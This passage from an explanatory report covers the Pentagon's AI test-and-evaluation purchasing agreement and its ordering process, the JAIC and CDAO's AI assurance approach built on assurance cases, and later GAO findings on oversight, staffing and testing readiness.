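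Pinelis had made the case for the contract the day before. New military technology often fails in the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and regular use, because nobody has the money or a suitable contract to buy it. She said vendors needed a connection to the troops to cross that gap, and "that connection is funding and that connection is a contract vehicle", according to Nextgov. The JAIC was also preparing a contract for getting data ready for AI, and a purchasing program called Tradewind (later Tradewinds) to speed up AI purchases more generally.

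The testing agreement could provide only part of that connection. An agency could use it to hire a tester without an open competition, but had to pay from its own budget. The agreement covered testing but not the purchase of systems that passed. It could help a promising prototype held back by the lack of a credible test, but a good test report might not be enough if the prototype had no sponsor with money to buy it.

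According to Edwards (2021), the services included preparing data sets, developing test harnesses, analyzing models' outputs, and planning and documenting tests. Vendors' tools had to work with the Joint Common Foundation. Technica (2022), one of the vendors, later listed possible subjects for orders, including speech and language software, image analysis, autonomous systems, and ways to measure the mental and physical workload of troops using AI. The agreement could therefore pay for tests that JATIC's image tools did not cover.

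The results differed considerably from the plan:

| | Plan, February 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vendors | 15 to 25 agreements | 79 vendors: 44 small businesses and 35 large ones |
| Date of award | July 2021 | January 2022; JAIC announcement in February |

The JAIC presented the long list of vendors as good for competition. It gave buyers more choice and let small companies take part. It also made a place on the list worth less to each vendor, and a buyer might have many proposals to read.

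### How an agency places an order

The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) explains the procedure. Any contracting officer in the Defense Department or another federal agency could place a "call order", the term for an individual purchase under the agreement, and the CDAO charged no fee. Suppose a Coast Guard office wanted an independent test of a model that spots small boats:

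1. The office writes a description of the work, researches the market, estimates the cost and sets aside the money.
2. It sends a draft to the CDAO, which checks within four or five business days that the work falls within the agreement.
3. The contracting officer sends the request to every vendor if the order is worth more than $3,500. The guide recommends allowing ten days for proposals. A vendor that declines to bid has to explain why.
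4. Officials compare the proposals on price and on criteria they have announced, such as technical approach and past performance.
5. The contracting officer awards the order, informs the losing vendors, and reports the award to the CDAO within five business days.

An agency could skip the competition in a few cases, such as an urgent need or work that only one vendor could do. In the last step, the agency had to report the winner, the amount, how many vendors it asked and how many did not submit a proposal. If agencies followed the rules, the office should have a fairly complete record of how outside agencies used the agreement.

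### The two ceilings

News reports in 2021 valued the agreement at about $249 million, while the JAIC's announcement listed each agreement at "up to $15M." These figures can't both describe the same kind of limit, because $15 million for each of the 79 vendors would total nearly $1.2 billion.

The ordering guide sets a ceiling of $249,548,124 on all work over the life of the agreement and a limit of $15 million on each call order. The government could therefore place 16 orders of the maximum size, or a larger number of smaller ones. The difference appears to arise because the JAIC's announcement applied the limit on each order to a vendor's whole agreement.

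Neither figure is money a vendor received. Technica announced that it had won "a spot on" the agreement. Noblis' *Test & Evaluation (T&E) for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)* says that the center "awarded a BPA to Noblis" and two partners. Neither company gave a dollar amount, but readers could easily mistake such an award for a paid contract. Each company had won the right to compete for orders and would earn nothing until an agency chose it for one.

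### Orders and expiry

There is no public evidence of how much testing agencies bought this way. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E) BPA*, an undated entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, shows $0 spent or committed. This may mean that nobody placed an order, but the total would also be zero if the database had failed to link orders to the agreement. The entry also gives the agreement's ceiling as $15 million, which conflicts with the ordering guide, so it is not a reliable record on its own. The agreement's buyers and total value are also unestablished. USAspending, the government's official database, or the CDAO's own order reports would be better evidence.

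Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million government contract for related work, the second phase of JATIC, including further development of the XAI Toolkit. The company did not say which purchasing arrangement the CDAO had used, so the contract can't be counted as an order under the testing agreement.

The CDAO decided not to admit new vendors in fiscal year 2025, after reviewing its "needs and projections". Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)* reports the same decision for two other agreements, including one for hiring AI talent. It directs interested companies to the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, where they can offer products to the office. The decision could be due to weak demand or to the list already having 79 vendors. Existing vendors kept their places, and Tradewinds continued to describe the T&E agreement as open to all agencies.

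The ordering period ends on January 26, 2027. The ordering guide called for a review in the final year to decide whether to renew the contract, but no renewal or replacement was publicly known as of early December 2026. The department's promise to continue existing partnerships under the office's new name does not by itself extend the ordering period.

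## From testing to AI assurance, and the move into the CDAO

In January 2022 the JAIC created the post of chief of AI assurance and gave it to Pinelis. The job was wider than testing, because someone has to judge whether the scores that test software and contractors produce are a good enough reason to use a system. AI assurance means giving a particular audience well-founded reasons to believe that an AI system meets its requirements and that people will use it ethically.

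### One chief for testing and ethics

Pinelis had announced in December 2021 that she was leaving her post as testing chief. She took the new post part-time while also working as chief AI engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Because she held both jobs at once, an August 2023 podcast description that gives her laboratory title does not by itself show when she left the government.

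According to DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for 'AI assurance'*, Pinelis reported directly to the JAIC's director, Marine Corps Lieutenant General Michael Groen. She was to oversee two other chiefs, one for test and evaluation and one for Responsible AI, the department's program for applying its five ethical principles. The JAIC had not yet hired either. It had been looking for a Responsible AI chief since October, after Alka Patel left, and its policy lead, Sunmin Kim, was filling in.

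JAIC spokeswoman Sarah Flaherty said one goal of joining the teams was "the operationalization of the Responsible AI principles through a robust assurance process". For example, one principle is that people should be able to govern an AI system. Ethics staff can explain what that means, but testers have to check whether an operator can switch the system off.

The arrangement continued after the merger of June 2022. Pinelis led the CDAO's AI assurance directorate, with Jon Elliott in charge of testing and Diane Staheli in charge of Responsible AI.

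### Arguments, evidence and justified confidence

Elliott put the idea into a formula in his August 2022 slides: "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". The formula means that an audience needs both. Evidence includes test scores, records of how developers collected their data, and the results of user trials. An argument explains why that evidence supports a particular use.

A vehicle detector's recall of 91 percent, for instance, is evidence, but it is a reason to use the detector only if someone can argue that 91 percent is enough for the mission and that the test images resemble what the drone will see. Confidence is justified when it matches the strength of the arguments and evidence, so good assurance work should sometimes make people trust a system less.

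Pinelis said the approach could combine test metrics with "formal mathematical reasoning" and qualitative arguments. Mathematics can sometimes cover cases that tests cannot. Engineers might prove that a short control program never sends a drone outside a permitted area, whatever inputs it receives. They could not give a similar proof that a model recognizes every truck, because nobody has an exact definition of what a truck looks like.

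An assurance case sets all this out as a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The method came from outside the JAIC. In October 2021, Pinelis listed assurance cases among the frameworks in progress and credited them to the Institute for Defense Analyses, Britain's defense laboratory and a military center for test statistics.

In an invented case for the vehicle detector, the main claim is that analysts can use the detector to search daytime desert video, provided they check each detection before anyone acts on it.

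| Supporting claim | Invented evidence | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds enough vehicles | It found 870 of 960 in held-out day images, or 91%; the mission requires 85% | Some test images were also in the training data |
| The test images resemble the mission | Light, height and terrain match those of 20 recent flights | The enemy starts covering vehicles with netting |
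| Analysts catch false alarms | In a trial, they rejected 285 of 300 false detections | Analysts become careless after months of routine work |
| The unit will notice if performance falls | Analysts search a sample of video by hand each week | The unit drops the weekly check during heavy fighting |

The main claim depends on all four supporting claims. A reviewer who is 95 percent sure of each should be only 81 percent sure that all four are true if the claims are independent (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). If they are not, the figure could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent. A long case can therefore look thorough even though it depends on many assumptions, any of which could be false.

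### What different audiences need

Pinelis wanted to "tailor assurance arguments to the specific audience of interest" and named soldiers, acquisition officials and international allies as examples. Elliott's list of audiences also included commanders, regulators and taxpayers.

A soldier using the hypothetical detector mainly needs to know when to rely on it. Examples of vehicles it missed, practice on familiar ground and a clear rule to stop using it at dusk would help them more than a confidence interval.

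The purchasing official has to choose between vendors and defend the choice. To do that, the official needs every vendor's scores on the same held-out images, proof that the product meets the contract's requirements, and an estimate of what retraining and retesting will cost.

An ally may not have access to classified test images and may fly over forest instead of desert. It might want to run its own test, check that the detector works with its equipment, and ask its lawyers whether the planned use is legal under its own rules.

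Tailoring is risky if it hides a weakness from one of these audiences. If soldiers learn that the detector performs poorly at night but the ally sees only the overall recall of 90 percent, the ally will trust the detector too much. The level of detail can vary, but everyone needs to know the same limits.

### How a persuasive case can be wrong

People who write an assurance case often want the system approved, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. In the invented example, every daytime image might come from summer. The detector could do much worse in winter, when shadows are longer, but the table would look just as complete. An independent reviewer whose job is to defeat each claim is more likely to notice the missing winter images.

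At an event that Air & Space Forces Magazine covered in April 2025, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described tests of a dogfighting program developed by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation, but when the agency put it in a real aircraft, safety pilots switched it off because of the novel maneuvers that had excited its developers. The simulation was good evidence that the program could win a simulated fight, but not that pilots would let it fly.

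The CDAO also wanted people with little expertise to draft evaluation plans. Its July 2022 information sheet, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation*, says its frameworks and tools would help working-level staff produce "defensible drafts", leaving experts free to review them. This was a reasonable response to a shortage of experts. But a template can help a novice write a convincing plan that misses the main danger, so the method depends on having enough reviewers.

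### Turning ethical principles into requirements

The department's principles require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. While still testing chief, Pinelis told a government technology summit that testing would play "an incredibly big role" in making sure programs followed ethical processes, according to ExecutiveGov. She acknowledged that the difficulty was making the principles measurable.

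Some principles are fairly easy to translate into measurable requirements. For the detector, "governable" could mean that an operator can switch it off within two seconds in at least 99 of 100 trials. "Traceable" could mean that an investigator can identify the image and model version behind any detection. "Responsible" is harder because it concerns the judgment and care of the people using the system. Even a good measure may cover only part of a principle. For example, an operator who can switch the detector off in two seconds may not recognize when to do it.

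By July 2022 the CDAO was warning programs not to expect "magic 'RAI' numbers" for Responsible AI. It told them to combine several methods and sources of evidence in an assurance case. This was more realistic than trying to quantify every ethical requirement, since a program could argue openly that it met the requirements it couldn't measure. It also left more to reviewers' judgment.

Some programs had not yet written requirements. In the summer of 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten military organizations about one AI use each. Four said their system had no requirements that matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, six priorities for putting the principles into practice, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously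 monitor the system's outputs. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. In the four cases without matching requirements, testers would have had no agreed ethical requirement to test against.

### "Fast enough and better"

Pinelis also publicly argued for testing. On June 24, 2021, she joined Groen and Patel at a Pentagon news conference on the JAIC's progress, recorded by DVIDS, the military's media service. Six months later, the center combined its testing work, which Pinelis led, with its ethics work, which Patel led.

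In her October 2021 talk, Pinelis called testing "an opportunity for asymmetric advantage", meaning an edge that rivals cannot easily match. She based her "fast enough and better" argument on this idea. A military gains little by fielding a system first if troops refuse to use it or it fails in combat. But she didn't explain how to determine how fast is fast enough. If a rival has a useful system two years earlier, better testing may not make up for the lost time.

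At a 2022 symposium, Pinelis said that "no system will ever be perfect" but that technology given to troops had to be "an asset and not a liability", according to GovCIO's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022). By that standard, withholding an imperfect but helpful system from troops also does harm. The CDAO planned to build an assurance "test case" showing how AI could support troops' missions, though it is not publicly known whether it finished one. In 2023 Pinelis discussed assurance with wider audiences on two podcasts, ChinaTalk and TechSequences.

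Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the opposing view in January 2026, listing test and evaluation among the barriers to AI that the department now treated as "operational risks". He said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to AI Spectrum India's *Pentagon moves to fast track AI, names new chief digital officer*. Wallin had a narrower concern about "getting bogged down in process", and said that software for personnel offices should be tested very differently from a weapon.

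Pinelis's method already allowed for Wallin's point, because testers scaled each step to the mission. She answered the broader complaint by saying that testing should be "rigorous and timely" and continue throughout a system's life, instead of holding everything up at the end. That would reduce delay but not remove it, because some problems, such as analysts becoming careless, may take months to appear. If testers skip those checks, the problems will only be discovered later. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, warned in April 2025 that if the military rushed AI into the field to beat China, it would find out on the battlefield that systems "don't work as intended".

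### What passed into the CDAO

Elliott gave his talk ten months after Pinelis's and two months after the merger. Much of the wording was the same.

| | Pinelis, JAIC, October 2021 | Elliott, CDAO, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of advantage | Test and evaluation | AI assurance |
| Generalizing from test results | "Difficult to impossible" | "Difficult" |
| Frameworks | Seven | The same seven |
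| Research topics | Six | The same six, plus testing after fielding |
| Scaling across the department | In two years | In two years |
| Roadmap with DOT&E | Seven goals | Not mentioned |

The new research topic addressed the problem that the evidence in any assurance case written before fielding goes out of date as the system and its surroundings change. The CDAO wanted to know what instruments a fielded system needed for continuous monitoring, and when people should intervene. Elliott ended by asking his audience how AI programs were testing their systems and what metrics they should use. The office evidently still had much to learn about practice elsewhere in the department.

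Pinelis had said that the JAIC and the DOT&E were building a roadmap for AI and autonomy. Its goals were to:

- test throughout a system's life
- improve test methods and develop new ones
- invest in shared infrastructure and data tools
- adopt systematic processes and common architectures
- train a workforce in both AI and testing
- form long-term partnerships with industry, universities, allies and other agencies
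- use research and those partnerships to tackle unsolved problems, such as testing for Responsible AI and cybersecurity.

Her slide gave no deadlines, budgets or responsible officials for these goals. The roadmap's absence from Elliott's talk does not prove that the offices abandoned it. GAO's December 2025 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*, listed selected plans for modernizing military testing, including two from the DOT&E but none the DOT&E had made jointly with the JAIC or CDAO. Some of the work went ahead separately, including the CDAO's JATIC software and the DOT&E's 2024 manual on testing AI.

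The forecast date slipped from October 2023, two years after Pinelis's talk, to August 2024, two years after Elliott's. Both slides said only "Scaling to DoD Enterprise". If that meant starting to offer common methods and tools, the CDAO roughly met the later date with its 2024 frameworks and JATIC. If it meant that testers across the department would be using those methods and tools, Air Force evidence from 2023 and GAO's 2025 survey suggest that the forecast was too optimistic.

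### The assurance office after Pinelis

Elliott later became the CDAO's director of assurance and assessment. David Jin also led the assurance division, where he developed tools for testing and continuous monitoring, including the department's approach to evaluating generative AI and large language models, according to his CDAO biography, *David Jin*. The biography doesn't include results from those evaluations.

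Both men have since moved to jobs delivering AI. Jin led the launch of GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff access to generative AI, and then became an acting deputy chief of the CDAO. Elliott took over the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which leads the department's adoption of the most advanced commercial models, according to the CDAO's *Jonathan Elliott*. They may have brought good testing habits to those projects, but the assurance office lost two experienced leaders. It is not publicly clear who runs it now.

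In 2025, the CDAO awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it was not open about how it had tested such models. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defense official said the department would assess the models' risks during prototyping, but declined to elaborate. Shanahan called the answer a "missed opportunity" to explain the testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that the models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military uses. A contract to build prototypes does not put a model into operation, so later testing could still have been adequate. But Elliott had listed taxpayers among the audiences for assurance, and the official gave them very little evidence.

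Shanahan said that the CDAO's transfer to the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025 signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network in 2026 that the move had made AI "more prominent" and helped the office work faster. The under secretary also sets policy for developmental testing, which could make AI tests easier to coordinate. But the same official is leading the push to adopt AI quickly, so the assurance staff now work for someone with a strong interest in avoiding delay.

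The CDAO's Responsible AI Division continued to combine testing and ethics. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to build trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring" while reducing policy barriers (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, October 2026). But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. CDAO officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest during the office's restructuring. By then, the department had reported 378 uses of AI. The staffing figures exclude testers in the armed services, who do much of the work, but three people can review few assurance cases in detail.

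The department's Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 Responsible AI plan were unfinished in April 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms, so testers may have to judge a model almost entirely by its outputs. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address a staff shortage.

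The CDAO, now called the Super Intelligence Office, has more authority over policy than over individual programs. It issues guidance on Responsible AI, and the armed services and defense agencies carry it out. Congress expanded the office's role in December 2025 by requiring a team under the CDAO to develop a framework for assessing AI models across the department. The framework must cover testing, security and "compliance with ethical principles", according to Lawfare, so the combined approach has a basis in law. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the law calls for assessments of major AI systems by 2028 and ends the team by 2030.

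### Was the Pentagon ready to test AI?

Shanahan said in April 2025 that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" for the pace of updates to AI and similar software. The services were used to upgrading software in "blocks" every couple of years, with several stages of testing, but AI might need updates within "hours and days", especially in a war. He suggested training qualified AI testers in combat units, because sending every update to a central test facility would take too long. This was the opinion of an experienced insider who had left the JAIC five years earlier, but the problem he described follows directly from the way developers update AI.

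GAO's December 2025 audit covered weapons in general. GAO compared the department's policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and regularly asking users for feedback. The policies did not fully reflect any of them. GAO also examined eight programs, including the F-35 fighter and the Ford-class aircraft carrier, and found that nearly half had not consulted testers when planning how to acquire the system. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

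The audit's only point specifically about AI was that a 2023 DOT&E plan had called for updated guidance on testing AI-enabled systems. DOT&E has since issued its manual. The wider findings still matter for AI because the testing rules depend on how the department buys a system. Programs in its software acquisition track must plan for repeated cycles of testing, but major weapons programs have no such general requirement. A vehicle detector bought as software could therefore get more suitable testing than the same detector built into a new aircraft.

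In June 2026, GAO reported that staff cuts at the DOT&E "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The DOT&E, which was the JAIC's partner on the roadmap, now has fewer people to oversee the testing of AI in weapons, although GAO's finding was not specific to AI either.
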